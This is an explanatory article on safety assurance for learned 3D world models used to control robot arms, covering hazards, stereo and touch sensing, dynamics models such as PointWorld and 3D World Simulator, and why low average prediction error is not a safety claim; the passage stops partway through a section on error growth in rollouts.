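# Safety assurance for learned 3D world models used to control robots

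## What a learned 3D world model is and what safety assurance means

A world model is a learned model that predicts how a scene will change, given its present state and an action. A 3D world model predicts a state that includes explicit positions in space. For a robot, the state describes its own arm and the objects around it, the action is a small movement command, and the prediction gives their positions a fraction of a second later. *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) defines safety assurance as the process of developing justified confidence that a system will operate acceptably safely in its intended context.

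The running example is a robot arm that picks up a glass of water from a table where a person is working. If the arm relies on a world model, someone has to decide whether the model's predictions are good enough for that particular table, glass and person.

In symbols, write sₜ for the state of the scene at step t and aₜ for the robot's action at that step. The world model is a function f:

ŝₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

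The hat in ŝₜ₊₁ marks a prediction. The same action in the same state can have different outcomes, so many models return a probability distribution, which *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) writes as p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). A rollout is a chain of predictions made by feeding ŝₜ₊₁ back into f with the next action to get ŝₜ₊₂, and so on.

The robot never has sₜ itself, only camera images, depth readings and sometimes touch signals. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes an encoder e, which turns the history hₜ of observations and actions into an internal state zₜ = e(hₜ), and the model predicts from zₜ. If the encoder loses track of the person's hand behind the glass, every later prediction starts from a scene without a hand.

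### Simulators, video models and policies

Engineers write a physics simulator by hand, specifying the equations of motion, shapes, masses and friction. A learned model gets f from recordings. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its predicted next states are close to the recorded ones. Mei and colleagues explain that learned models are appealing because simulators simplify physics to keep the computation feasible and do badly with cloth and other soft objects.

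A learned model's assumptions are harder to inspect than those of a hand-coded simulator. If a hand-coded simulator treats a glass as rigid, an engineer can find that assumption in the code and dispute it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues note that a learned model rests on assumptions about its data and about how far it generalises. Engineers normally test an unproven policy in a trusted simulator, but a learned simulator is itself unproven, as Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*.

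A video world model predicts future camera images without keeping an explicit 3D scene. Its output can look like a photograph, but it doesn't include the distance between, for example, a glass and a person's wrist, so another program has to estimate it from the pixels. A 3D world model gives the distance directly, so its errors can be measured in centimetres. The model can still be inaccurate, as Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*.

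A policy is the program that maps what a robot senses to its next action, whereas a world model takes an action as input and predicts its consequence. World action models do both in one network. Wang, Zhang and colleagues argue that this is a drawback, because shared data and representations allow one fault to corrupt both the prediction and the action.

A 3D world model can represent a scene in several ways. A point is a position in space, usually with a colour, and a cloud of points traces the visible surface of an object. A voxel is a small box in a regular 3D grid, either occupied or empty. A 3D Gaussian is a soft coloured blob, and many of them together can be rendered as an image from any viewpoint. A latent state is the compressed set of numbers in which a model stores a scene, and a person cannot read it directly. One system can combine all four, as 3D World Simulator does in *Hybrid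 Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation* (2026).

World models are older than their 3D versions. Early systems updated an internal model from experience, then used experience simulated by that model to improve their behaviour. In the late 2010s, Deep Visual Foresight predicted future pixels from a robot's actions, and *World Models* (2018) trained controllers for simple games inside a learned latent environment. PlaNet then planned in latent states without decoding them into images, Dreamer trained policies on latent rollouts, and MuZero planned moves in board and video games without reconstructing the board or screen. DayDreamer brought latent rollouts to physical robots in 2022. Driving research produced explicit 3D models such as OccWorld, which forecasts the occupancy of the space around a car. In 2025 and 2026, 3D world models spread in manipulation. TesserAct predicts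 colour, depth and surface direction together, PointWorld represents both scene and action as moving 3D points, and 3D World Simulator adds touch and runs at 50 steps a second.

### Three uses, and the harm an error does in each

Robots query the model for planning while they work. A planner proposes candidate action sequences for reaching the glass, computes a rollout for each, scores the predicted endings and executes the best sequence. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) calls this role decision-time validation. Selecting the best score concentrates the model's optimistic mistakes in the actions that the robot executes. Suppose the model is right about ninety-nine candidates but wrongly predicts that one more, a fast swing, will end with the glass safely in the gripper. The planner picks the swing because the error makes it look best.

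Optimistic mistakes can be very common. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered successful demonstrations of simulated tabletop tasks, ran the altered versions to see which failed, and recorded the predictions of a released version of Cosmos Policy, a world action model. On one group of tasks, the model gave 79% of 484 failing sequences a value above 0.5, the study's threshold for predicted success. Given one success and one failure, it valued the success higher about half the time, which is no better than chance.

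Developers also use the model to produce training data. The policy practises in rollouts instead of on the real arm, which avoids many real attempts and the breakages they cause, but errors in the model can teach it the wrong behaviour. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes rollouts that show a successful grasp where the real grasp fails. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns reward, including the failing grasp. The problem can grow during training because the policy's actions drift away from those in the model's data. The finished policy may never query the world model again, in which case monitoring the model during operation would miss the fault.

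Training in a world model can still improve a policy. Jiang and colleagues started some rollouts close to critical moments and updated the model once with data from the improved policy. Average success on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, rose from 40.5% to 69.5%. An earlier method without these precautions reached 50.9%.

The remaining use is testing, in which developers run a policy inside the model and count its successes before trying it on a real robot. A model that overestimates success can lead them to approve a policy that isn't ready. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared success rates predicted by world models with those from a conventional simulator, for four policies on three two-armed tasks. Baseline models showed completed tasks after failed grasps, and they overestimated success most for the weakest policies. On the line fitted to the results, a 10% success rate in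 the simulator corresponds to a predicted rate of about 18%.

A world model can predict the correct success rate and still be wrong about how the robot fails. *WorldFailBench* (2026) gives a case in which the robot fails while putting the object down in the reference run, but the model predicts a failure while the robot is carrying it. Each counts as one failure, even though the harm can differ. If the object is a full glass, a bad placement wets the table, but a glass dropped on the way can land on a person's hands.

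### The terms of a safety argument

The ISO standard *Safety of machinery* (2010) defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The standard does not cover property damage, so a glass that shatters on an empty floor does not count as harm. The UK's product-safety regulator, OPSS, includes property damage in its definition of harm in its 2021 risk lexicon. Safety assurance for a robot that handles breakable things needs this wider definition.

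NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) distinguishes verification, which determines how far a model complies with its own specifications, from validation, which determines how accurately it represents the real world for its intended uses. Verification can fail because of simple mistakes. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, examined the released code of a model that predicts the motion of a four-legged robot and found that the evaluation program fed each command to the model one step late. Validation requires comparing the model's predictions with the real world, or at least with good recordings of it. Safety assurance for learned models probably has to rely more on validation, since nobody can specify in advance what each of a million parameters should be.

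Validation also applies only to the range of inputs over which it was done. NASA defines a model's domain of validation as the region of inputs where its responses compare favourably with the reference data. The model's limits are broader and bound all the inputs for which it returns results. A neural network's limits are much broader than its domain of validation, because it will return a prediction for almost any input of the right format.

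An operating envelope is the declared range of scenes, actions and prediction lengths within which a developer claims that the model is valid. For the glass, it might cover upright tumblers at most three-quarters full, arm speeds below a quarter of a metre per second, and predictions up to two seconds ahead. Oefinger and colleagues also require the model to detect and reject inputs from outside the envelope. This is hard because the boundary is determined by the training data and nobody designed it.

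A safety case combines these pieces. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

### The hazards of a glass of water

ISO defines a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm. Four such events matter most when the arm reaches for the glass, and each depends on different physical quantities.

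| Hazardous event | Possible harm | What the model has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| The arm drops the glass | Cuts from shards; a broken glass | Whether the grip will hold, given the weight of glass and water, the friction of a possibly wet surface, the grip force and the arm's acceleration |
| The gripper crushes the glass | Shards close to the person's hands | The force at each finger, and the load at which this particular glass breaks |
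| Water spills | A slippery floor; damaged papers or electronics; scalds, if the drink is hot | The tilt of the glass and the motion of the water inside it as the arm speeds up, turns and stops |
| The arm or the glass hits the person | Bruises, cuts or worse | The space through which the arm will sweep, and where the person's hands and head could be until the arm can stop |

A robot arm must grip an object firmly enough to hold it without crushing it, so a developer who distrusts the model's estimate of friction cannot simply make the arm grip harder. The predicted force has to fall within a range, and a model that stores only shape and colour has no variable for force. *RoboWorld* (2026) lists contact-rich object dynamics, the physics of gripping, as a key limitation of its own model.

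The robot's action does not determine where the person's hand goes next, so the model has to cover the range of movements the person could plausibly make, not only the most likely one.

Xu and colleagues introduced faults into good demonstrations, including a weak grip, a slip while carrying, an early release and a tilted wrist. They also tested predictions on a real arm that picked up and placed a cup, using 30 failing action sequences across two evaluations. A model with extra training on successful demonstrations alone predicted an ending closer to the recorded success than to the recorded failure in 27 of the 30. When the training data also included verified failures, the count fell to 10 for one trained model and 12 for another, a large improvement that still left about a third of the failures looking like successes.

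### Why low average prediction error is not a safety claim

Developers often summarise a model by its average prediction error, the mean distance between predicted and real states over many test recordings. Suppose a scene has 10,000 points, of which 200 lie on the glass. The model predicts that the glass stays in the gripper when it has slipped by 10 centimetres, but places every other point correctly. The average error is 2 millimetres.

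An average of distances also ignores direction. A forecast that puts the person's hand 3 centimetres too far from the arm scores the same as one that puts it 3 centimetres too near, but only the first error makes a collision more likely. The test recordings matter too. Oefinger and colleagues point out that a model trained on logged behaviour is reliable only for the actions in the log, while a new policy or planner will take others.

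Realistic images are also a poor guide to a model's accuracy. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a recording in which a humanoid robot fails to lift a milk carton. The model's video of the same attempt shows a clean lift with every object intact, although the text prompt stated that the lift failed. When Oefinger and colleagues compared two driving models, the one with the better video quality followed commanded actions less well.

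Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest asking whether an error changes a decision that matters for safety. Let A be the set of plans open to the robot in state z. Let G(M, z, A) list the safety-relevant relations that follow from a model M, such as which plans are feasible, how the safest ones rank and how much margin they leave. For a reference model M and an altered model M′, the decision-critical error is

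DCE(M, M′) = 1 if G(M, z, A) ≠ G(M′, z, A), and 0 otherwise.

A 10-centimetre error about a book at the far end of the table will usually score 0, while a 2-centimetre error about the person's elbow may score 1. The measure depends on the planner and the set of plans. It also needs a reference to compare against, and getting one is the hard part at a real table.

Singh's audit gives the clearest measured case, using a legged robot instead of an arm. Policies trained inside the released model could walk in a separate physics simulation. Singh then trained 18 copies of the model further on data from that simulation. All 18 predicted better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced policies that failed. A developer who ranked the models by prediction error would have preferred all 13 to the original, which worked. The audit covers one robot, one gait and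 flat ground, with no hardware tests, so the proportion of failures should not be generalized to other systems. In a secondary test closer to the actual use, Singh took a policy that could already walk and ran it inside each model. Its performance there ranked the models well, and better than prediction error did.

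## How sensor readings become a 3D scene

The input side of 3D World Simulator is a good example of how a robot builds a scene from its sensors, because *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation* describes its camera layout, grid size and training losses in detail. The robot is ALOHA, which has two arms and works at a table.

### From five cameras to one cloud of points

Three fixed stereo cameras cover the table, one from above and one from each side, and each wrist carries another. A stereo camera takes two pictures from lenses a few centimetres apart. A spot on an object appears at slightly different horizontal positions in the two pictures, and this shift, the disparity, is larger for closer objects. *FoundationStereo* (2025), a neural network for matching stereo images from scenes outside its training data, finds the disparity at each pixel, which gives the depth.

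Software then turns pixels into points. Let Z be the depth at pixel (u, v), f the focal length in pixels and (u₀, v₀) the centre of the image. The point's sideways and vertical positions relative to the camera are

X = (u − u₀)Z / f and Y = (v − v₀)Z / f.

A rotation and a shift, determined by the camera's position and orientation, then convert the point to a coordinate frame shared by all five cameras.

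The fingertips have FlexiTac pads, thin sheets that measure pressure on a grid of 12 by 32 cells. The system calculates the pads' positions from the arm's joint angles and adds their readings to the point cloud as extra points. Each point has seven numbers: three for position, three for colour and one for touch. Finally, the system discards every point outside a box of 0.52 by 0.32 by 0.28 metres that the developers set by hand.

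### Compressing the points into a grid

As many as 300,000 points can remain. An encoder averages the points inside each small voxel, then merges neighbouring voxels in stages until it has a latent grid of 32 by 16 by 32 cells, with eight numbers in each. Dividing the box by the grid gives the size of a cell:

520 / 32 ≈ 16 mm, 320 / 16 = 20 mm, 280 / 32 ≈ 9 mm.

The whole scene becomes about 131,000 numbers, compared with up to 2.1 million in the cloud.

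A decoder reverses the process. It predicts which voxels are occupied at three increasingly fine resolutions, then places particles at continuous positions around the occupied ones. Each visual particle is a 3D Gaussian. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the sum of four losses:

- The voxel loss compares predicted occupancy with recorded occupancy at each resolution. It also covers colour, and touch where there are readings.
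- The particle loss measures the distance from each predicted particle to the nearest recorded point, and from each recorded point to the nearest particle, and adds the two averages. It includes a term for colour.
- For the render loss, the system draws the Gaussians as images from the training cameras' positions and compares them with the real images. It compares depth too, but only at pixels with a valid depth reading.
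- The consistency loss compares the latents of two random samples of points from the same moment. Without it, the latent could change when nothing in the scene has moved.

All four losses depend on the robot's own sensors. If the stereo network misses a glass, the glass is also missing from the occupancy and particle position targets, so the model can score well on both without representing the glass. The colour images still show it, so the render loss probably trains the model to reproduce the glass's appearance on whatever surface the depth data contains.

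The decoder can recover some detail smaller than a cell. Each cell's eight numbers encode more than whether it is full, neighbouring cells add context, and the decoder learns during training which shapes are common. *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation* adds particles in the decoder because voxels alone can be too coarse, according to its project page. But if two different scenes produce the same latent, the decoder has to produce the same output for both.

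A drinking glass has a rim about 2 mm thick. A human fingertip is about 15 mm wide and can fit almost entirely inside one cell. A gripper pad can occupy the same cells whether it is touching the glass or 5 mm away. The decoder may draw a clean edge in each case, but the edge could come from typical training scenes instead of this one. Small parts also contribute few points to an averaged loss. The developers give extra weight to objects and contact areas, which should help, but the paper includes no test of the smallest detail that survives compression.

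### How stereo depth error grows with distance

If B is the baseline, the distance between the two lenses, and d is the disparity, then Z = fB / d. A small disparity error Δd therefore causes a depth error of about

ΔZ ≈ Z² Δd / (fB).

*StereoPolicy* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used cameras with a 63 mm baseline on real robots. If the focal length is 640 pixels and the disparity error is half a pixel, the depth error at 0.6 metres is 0.36 × 0.5 / (640 × 0.063), or about 4.5 mm. At 1.2 metres it is four times as large, about 18 mm, which is twice the shortest side of a grid cell.

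Moving the lenses apart reduces the overlap between their views, so a longer baseline is not always better, although the formula suggests it is. In simulation, Han and colleagues found that their stereo policy worked best with a baseline of about a tenth of the distance to the object.

The matching error can also exceed half a pixel when the network matches the wrong spot. A three-pixel mismatch at 0.6 metres gives an error of about 27 mm. Developers often measure stereo accuracy on a flat board with a printed texture, which makes matching easy. *High-Definition 5MP Stereo Vision Sensing for Robotics* (2026), which evaluates the company NODAR's own stereo software, argues that such boards hide the large, sporadic errors that matter in use, and tests on people and curved objects instead.

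### Transparent and shiny objects

Glass is about the worst material for this pipeline because much of the light that reaches the lenses comes from the background and bends as it passes through the glass. Polished steel is also difficult because its highlights shift with the viewpoint. *UA-Depth* (Cao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting errors as holes, structured noise and biased depth. Biased depth is probably more dangerous than a hole, because software can detect a missing value, but a biased value looks like any other reading.

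Han and colleagues trained a real arm to hang mugs on a holder, using policies that differed in their visual input. Each policy had 20 attempts per mug.

| Visual input | Plastic mug | Steel mug | Glass mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour images | 12 | 10 | 1 |
| Colour and depth | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| Point cloud, with an encoder made for point clouds | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Stereo image pairs, with no depth calculation | 15 | 13 | 3 |

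The glass mug is missing entirely from the point cloud shown in the study. The study tested policies, not world models, and 3D World Simulator gets its depth from FoundationStereo, which may handle glass better. But none of the simulator's six ALOHA tasks involves a drinking glass, so its performance on one is unknown.

Depth errors on glass can be larger than a grid cell even when the object does appear. *Monocular One-Shot Metric-Depth Alignment for RGB-Based Robot Grasping* (2025) tested depth estimates from a single colour camera on ten transparent objects. The researchers found the true depth by replacing each object with an opaque one of the same shape in the same place. For objects standing on a table, the mean error was about 23 mm, and 27% of pixels were wrong by more than 5%, or 3 cm at a distance of 0.6 metres.

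One remedy is to repair the depth and report which parts remain doubtful. UA-Depth starts with a network that estimates the shape of a scene from one image, but not its absolute size. It scales that estimate to fit the valid sensor readings, fills the holes, and then jointly refines the depth and an uncertainty value for each pixel. It had the best average rank on a benchmark of eight datasets it had not trained on, and its clearest gains were on transparent and reflective objects. Cao and colleagues also found that the uncertainty improved estimates of object position and grasp selection. 3D World Simulator's input doesn't include such a value, since none of the seven numbers for each point is a confidence.

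### Hidden objects and stale memory

A hand behind the glass produces no points if every camera's view of it is blocked. The encoder computes features only where there are points, and the input has no label for "unseen", so an unobserved region looks the same as free space. A planner may then choose a path through that region. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out that a delay in execution can leave too little time to stop.

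Explicit 3D input doesn't solve this problem. In *ContactWorld* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a robot had to find and grasp an object inside an enclosure that blocked the outside camera's view. It succeeded in 2 of 30 trials with a world model that used a point cloud from that camera, and in 9 of 30 with one that used ordinary images from a wrist camera. When the robot had to insert a peg and the relevant parts were in view, the point cloud model did better, with 18 successes to 8.

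Memory can help briefly. 3D World Simulator predicts from five frames of history, so a hand that disappears for one frame may still be in the other four. If the hand stays hidden for all five frames, the model has no view of it to use. Memory can also be out of date. If the person moves the glass while the arm blocks the view, the model may keep the glass in its old position.

### Calibration and timing errors

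The positions measured by all five cameras have to match. If one lens turns by 0.05 degrees relative to the other lens in its stereo pair, the disparity in the example above shifts by about 0.56 pixels, which puts an object at 0.6 metres about 5 mm too near or too far. Averaging more frames won't remove this error, because it has the same sign in every frame. If a whole camera turns by half a degree, its points at that distance move sideways by about 5 mm, and the combined point cloud can contain two copies of one wall of the glass.

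Locating the wrist cameras and touch pads also depends on the joint angles, so an error in those angles can place a recorded contact a few millimetres from the surface the finger is touching. Han and colleagues name calibration error as a weakness of explicit 3D input, but do not measure how it grows over weeks of use. Touch sensors also differ from one another when made, and their soft surface wears with use. Higuera, Arnaud and colleagues (2026), in *Visuo-Tactile World Models*, found it useful to retrain their touch encoder to allow for both.

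Timing errors matter most for the fastest-moving objects. If two cameras take their pictures 40 milliseconds apart, a hand moving at 1 metre per second travels 4 cm in between, and the point cloud shows it in two places. Higuera and colleagues aligned their recordings by timestamp and reduced them to six frames per second, a rate at which the same hand moves about 17 cm between frames.

Better depth estimates can also take too long to compute. In a real-world test by Han and colleagues, a policy that used colour and depth put a banana into a container in 14 of 20 attempts. A version that used depth from FoundationStereo succeeded once, and the researchers observed stale images and delayed actions. The test doesn't separate the effect of delay from that of errors in the depth itself. Processing time is not a safety problem when 3D World Simulator learns from recordings, but a robot that uses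 the model to plan beside a person needs an up-to-date scene.

### Anything from outside the box

According to its project page, *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation* assumes that the complex interactions happen inside a manually set workspace and that everything outside it is static or predictable with analytic models. It represents the room with a fixed 3D scan and the parts of the robot arms outside the workspace with a model of their joints. This assumption is reasonable for a laboratory table when nobody is working at it.

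A person sitting at the table violates the assumption. Most of their body is outside the box, and a reaching hand enters the model's input only when it crosses the boundary. Along the longest side, the middle of the box is 26 cm from the edge, so a hand moving at 1 metre per second gets there in about a quarter of a second. A camera may have captured the hand well before it crossed the boundary, but the cropping step deleted those points, so a safety filter that uses the cropped scene couldn't respond to them either.

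The model may have trouble with the hand even inside the box. The training recordings come from operators who controlled the arms remotely, and the task descriptions mention no person reaching in. A larger box would give more warning, but doubling every side would either enlarge each cell to about 32 by 40 by 18 mm or require eight times as many cells.

### Losing a camera

*Reinforcement Learning-Guided Retrieval with Soft Fusion for Robust Multimodal Imitation Learning* (2026) lists hardware faults, degraded signals and obstruction by the robot's own body as causes of camera failure, and notes that even methods designed for robustness recover only partly when a camera fails completely.

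Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, measured the effect of losing camera images on a real two-armed robot. Their policy received images from three cameras, a language instruction and the currents in the arms' motors, and planned its actions in short batches. When they blanked all three cameras for a random 10% of batches, the robot succeeded in 2 of 30 trials across six tasks, down from 14 of 30, and its arms sometimes jumped abruptly.

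They then trained another policy while repeatedly removing whichever input it relied on most. It succeeded in 15 of 30 trials with working cameras and 15 of 30 with interruptions. Each task had only five trials per condition, and the new policy never closed a zipper, which the original had done three times with working cameras. A policy trained with inputs removed at random, without the accompanying measure to balance reliance on them, succeeded in only 4 of 30 trials with all cameras working.

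These figures are for policies, and a world model could behave differently. In a system that merges several cameras into one point cloud, a failed camera may only reduce the number of points, and the encoder will still process the result as a valid scene. The system therefore needs a separate alarm for the loss of a camera.

### What touch adds

Even perfect cameras leave out quantities that decide whether the glass falls. Suppose the glass and water weigh 3.4 newtons and two fingers hold them from the sides. Friction has to support the weight, so each finger must press with a force of at least

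N = W / (2μ),

where W is the weight and μ the coefficient of friction. If μ is 0.4, each finger needs about 4.3 newtons. If the surface is wet and μ falls to 0.2, each needs 8.5, and accelerating upwards takes more. A dry glass and a damp one can look identical, as can a loose grip and a firm one. The camera doesn't measure weight, and ordinary colour images don't show whether the water is hot.

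Some of the readings come from touch sensors. A pressure pad measures how hard the finger presses. A force-field sensor also estimates the sideways pull on the fingertip, which helps show how close the glass is to slipping. None of the world models described here uses temperature as a touch input.

Higuera and colleagues compared a world model that used vision and touch with one that used vision alone. Both predict compressed images, not an explicit 3D scene. In one recording, a robot hand makes a wiping motion just above a cloth. The vision-only model predicted that the cloth would move, while the model with touch predicted much less movement. Across five tasks, touch reduced the error in the predicted paths of moving objects by about 33% on average and false motion of stationary objects by about 29%. False motion increased slightly on one task, drawing with a marker, but the difference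 was not statistically significant. On a real robot, success rose by up to 35%, but each task had only five trials, so the exact figure is unreliable.

ContactWorld is stronger evidence because Zhang and colleagues kept the model design, training and planner fixed while changing the sensors, and ran 900 real trials. On four tasks with one arm, average success was 31.7% with a point cloud alone, 45.0% with added images from a touch sensor, and 55.8% when they converted the same sensor's readings into a force field. Successful USB plug insertions rose from 2 in 30 to 9 in 30. In a separate simulated test, most of the gain from touch remained when the planner scored only the visual part of each predicted outcome, which suggests that touch improved the predictions themselves.

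Adding touch data didn't always help in ContactWorld's tests. Over 12 simulated tasks, adding touch images to point clouds slowed the growth of prediction error but lowered average success from 32.1% to 30.7%. On a second real robot, peg insertion with point clouds succeeded 17 times in 30 with a FlexiTac pad and 18 times without it. A force field from a different sensor raised the count to 24. 3D World Simulator also uses FlexiTac pads, but the FlexiTac result may not apply to it because it places touch readings in space as points, while ContactWorld encodes them separately. *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation* reports that policies with touch did much better than vision-only ones at assembling parts, but it doesn't compare the world model with and without touch on the same task.

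Touch data also arrives late. *VT-WAM* (2026) found across six real tasks that touch signals appear mainly around short contact events. The pads can detect that the glass has begun to slip, but they can't detect a person's hand before the arm touches it.

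## How the model predicts the effect of an action

Once the encoder has produced a scene, the dynamics model predicts how a planned movement of the arm will change it. PointWorld and 3D World Simulator are examples of the two main 3D designs. PointWorld follows individual points and predicts where each will go. 3D World Simulator predicts the next latent grid as a whole, without tracking anything from one moment to the next.

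### Moving tracked points

*PointWorld* (Huang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that starts from one or a few images with depth. Software removes the robot's own pixels and turns the rest into a cloud of scene points, thinned to a spacing of about 1.5 cm. A pretrained image network adds a description of local appearance to each point, which helps the model identify which points belong to the same object.

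The action is also a set of points. The software places 300 to 500 points on each gripper and uses the planned joint angles and a file describing the robot's shape to compute their positions for the next ten steps of 0.1 seconds. The model therefore has the gripper's planned position even when an object hides the gripper from the cameras.

A point-cloud network processes the scene and gripper points together and predicts a displacement for every scene point at every step. One pass predicts the whole second of motion and takes about 0.1 seconds, even for a batch of candidate movements.

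Only 1% to 5% of the points move, so a model could score well by predicting that nothing does. Huang and colleagues change the training loss to prevent this. For each point at each step, the loss is proportional to

w [ρ(p̂ − p) e⁻ˢ + s],

where p̂ is the predicted position and p the recorded one. The weight w is large for points that moved. The function ρ is the Huber loss, which grows more slowly than a square when the error is large. The number s is the model's own estimate of how unreliable the point is. A high s reduces the penalty for a wrong position but has a cost of its own, so it pays only where errors stay large. This protects training from bad recordings. But depth on glass is often bad, so the model may learn less from the points on a glass than from those on a box.

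The training set has about 2 million short trajectories, or 500 hours. The real data comes from DROID, a collection of recordings of a one-armed robot in many rooms, and the simulated data comes from BEHAVIOR-1K, in which a two-armed humanoid does household tasks. DROID has no 3D tracks, so the researchers computed them from stereo depth, re-estimated camera positions and software that follows pixels through a video. They checked the camera positions against the best-calibrated 1% of the original scenes and found a median difference of 1.8 cm and 1.9 degrees, so some of the motion the model learns from is probably wrong by more than the thickness of a glass's rim.

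| Training data | Test data | Mean error on moving points |
|---|---|---|
| DROID | New DROID recordings | 3.15 cm |
| DROID without one laboratory | That laboratory | 3.05 cm |
| Only that laboratory | That laboratory | 2.93 cm |
| Simulation | New simulated recordings | 0.87 cm |
| Simulation | DROID | 5.58 cm |
| DROID | Simulation | 14.60 cm |

The model transfers well to an unfamiliar laboratory, where in one example it follows a reflective glass bottle as the robot carries it. Without further training, the model transfers poorly between simulation and reality.

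An error of 3 cm is large for this task. Huang and colleagues note that even large motions move points by only a few centimetres in a second, so the error is about as big as the movement. The test on real recordings leaves out the 20% of points that a separate model rated least reliable, and these may include the hardest ones. Increasing the model's size from 50 million to 1 billion parameters lowered the error only slightly, from 3.31 to 3.12 cm.

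PointWorld also makes assumptions that matter near people. It receives no velocities, so at the start of each prediction it treats everything in the scene as motionless, including a hand already reaching for the glass. It assumes that the arm will follow its planned path exactly, even under load. It also has difficulty with thin objects such as pens and cables, because depth errors can be as large as the object.

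### Point-flow models that take no action

Some models that predict moving points don't take an action as input. *3DFlowAction* (Zhi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained one on 110,000 examples from videos of people and robots. Given an image and an instruction to hang a cup on a rack, the model generates a path for the cup, and a separate program finds arm movements that produce it. The system succeeded in 28 of 40 real attempts across four tasks. *RoboFlow4D* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) predicts the path of the gripper instead, also from images and text.

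Both groups call their systems flow world models, but neither system predicts the effect of a given action. *PointCast* (Ye, Worobel and colleagues, 2026) points out that a planner cannot use such a model to score a candidate action. If the planner proposes a fast swing towards the glass, the model cannot take that swing as input. It describes how a task should go, so it gives no evidence about what an unsafe movement would do.

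### Predicting the whole latent grid

3D World Simulator predicts all the numbers in the next latent grid directly from the five most recent grids and the action, which describes the position and opening of each gripper. This avoids a problem with tracking software, which can lose points when a gripper covers them or when a folded cloth covers much of itself.

The network is a 3D U-Net, which shrinks the grid, processes it at a coarse resolution and expands it again. At the coarsest level, 8 by 4 by 8 cells, every cell can use information from every other cell in the same frame and from its own earlier states. The network can therefore predict in a single step how a pull on one end of a rope affects the other end. It returns one grid per step, so it predicts a single future.

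A model that practises only on the next frame always starts from a correct history. In a rollout, the history soon consists of the model's own predictions, which contain errors that it never met in training. *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation* therefore trains on rollouts of K steps, with the loss

(1/K) Σ γᵏ⁻¹ ‖ẑₜ₊ₖ − zₜ₊ₖ‖²,

where k runs from 1 to K, ẑ is a predicted grid, z is the grid that the encoder computes from the real recording, and γ is 0.95. The tenth step counts about 63% as much as the first. The discount probably stops distant steps, which inherit the errors of all the earlier ones, from dominating the training. The developers begin with a small K and raise it gradually to keep training stable.

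They also add random noise to the history grids and give the network the noise strength. Training on these imperfect histories can teach the model to correct small errors instead of passing them on. The noise probably helps less with plausible mistakes. If the model has predicted that the glass is still in the gripper when it has slipped, the predicted history looks normal, so the network has no visible error to correct.

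### Accuracy over 200 steps

The developers compared 3D World Simulator with six other models on six ALOHA tasks, including assembling parts, folding cloth and threading rope. Cosmos, Robot4DGen and Interactive World Simulator predict video, with depth added. ParticleFormer, PointWorld and PGND predict how particles move. Every model ran open loop for 200 steps.

The main measure of geometric error is the Chamfer distance, defined as in the particle loss described earlier. It is the average distance from each predicted point to the nearest recorded point, plus the average distance from each recorded point to the nearest predicted point.

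| Model | Prediction | Whole scene | Manipulated object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D World Simulator | Voxel latent | 7.72 | 11.52 |
| Robot4DGen | Video and depth | 10.43 | 15.97 |
| Interactive World Simulator | Video and depth | 10.81 | 17.69 |
| Cosmos | Video and depth | 12.43 | 16.64 |
| ParticleFormer | Particles | 13.78 | 20.23 |
| PointWorld | Particles | 15.32 | 21.74 |
| PGND | Particles | 17.11 | 25.48 |

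The published comparison gives no unit for these distances. Another table in *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation* gives Chamfer distances of similar size in millimetres, so these are very likely in millimetres too. If the evaluation adds the two averages in the same way, points on the manipulated object are on average about 6 mm from their nearest match.

3D World Simulator's error is 26% lower than that of the next-best model, Robot4DGen, on the whole scene and 28% lower on the object. But all three particle models did worse than all three video models, so an explicit 3D state doesn't by itself make predictions more accurate. The developers report that the particle models degrade over long rollouts, especially where something blocks the view. The models differ in representation, network and training method, so the comparison can't show which of these gives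 3D World Simulator its advantage.

The figures are averages over the whole rollout, and the error at step 200 is probably higher. The Chamfer distance also ignores which point went where. Ye and colleagues give the example of a cloth that scores well because its outline is right, even though its corners are swapped. They tested this in their own model, PointCast, which normally compares each predicted point with the same point in the recording. When they trained it to match only the overall shape, its error on a cabinet's moving door or drawer rose by 79%. The mean error over all the cabinet's points hid this increase, falling from 9.66 to 6.51 mm, because it included the still body.

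Another version of 3D World Simulator was trained on Deform360, a dataset in which 41 cameras record grippers handling 198 everyday objects. It predicts only the object, without the table or the robot. Over 150 steps with objects it had not seen in training, its geometry was more accurate than that of ParticleFormer, the best of the particle models, with a Chamfer distance of 12.1 mm against 13.4 mm. Its images were worse, so choosing between the two by image quality would favor the model with less accurate geometry. It scored 14.8 against 15.6 on PSNR, a measure of pixel accuracy where higher is better, and 0.43 against 0.31 on LPIPS, a measure of visible difference where lower is better. The particle models move 3D Gaussians that already fit the object's appearance, whereas 3D World Simulator has to generate the appearance itself.

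### How errors grow in a rollout

Let e(t) be the distance between the predicted and true states at step t. At each step the model adds a new error of at most d, and the old error grows or shrinks by a factor of at most L. In the worst case,

e(t+1) = L e(t) + d.

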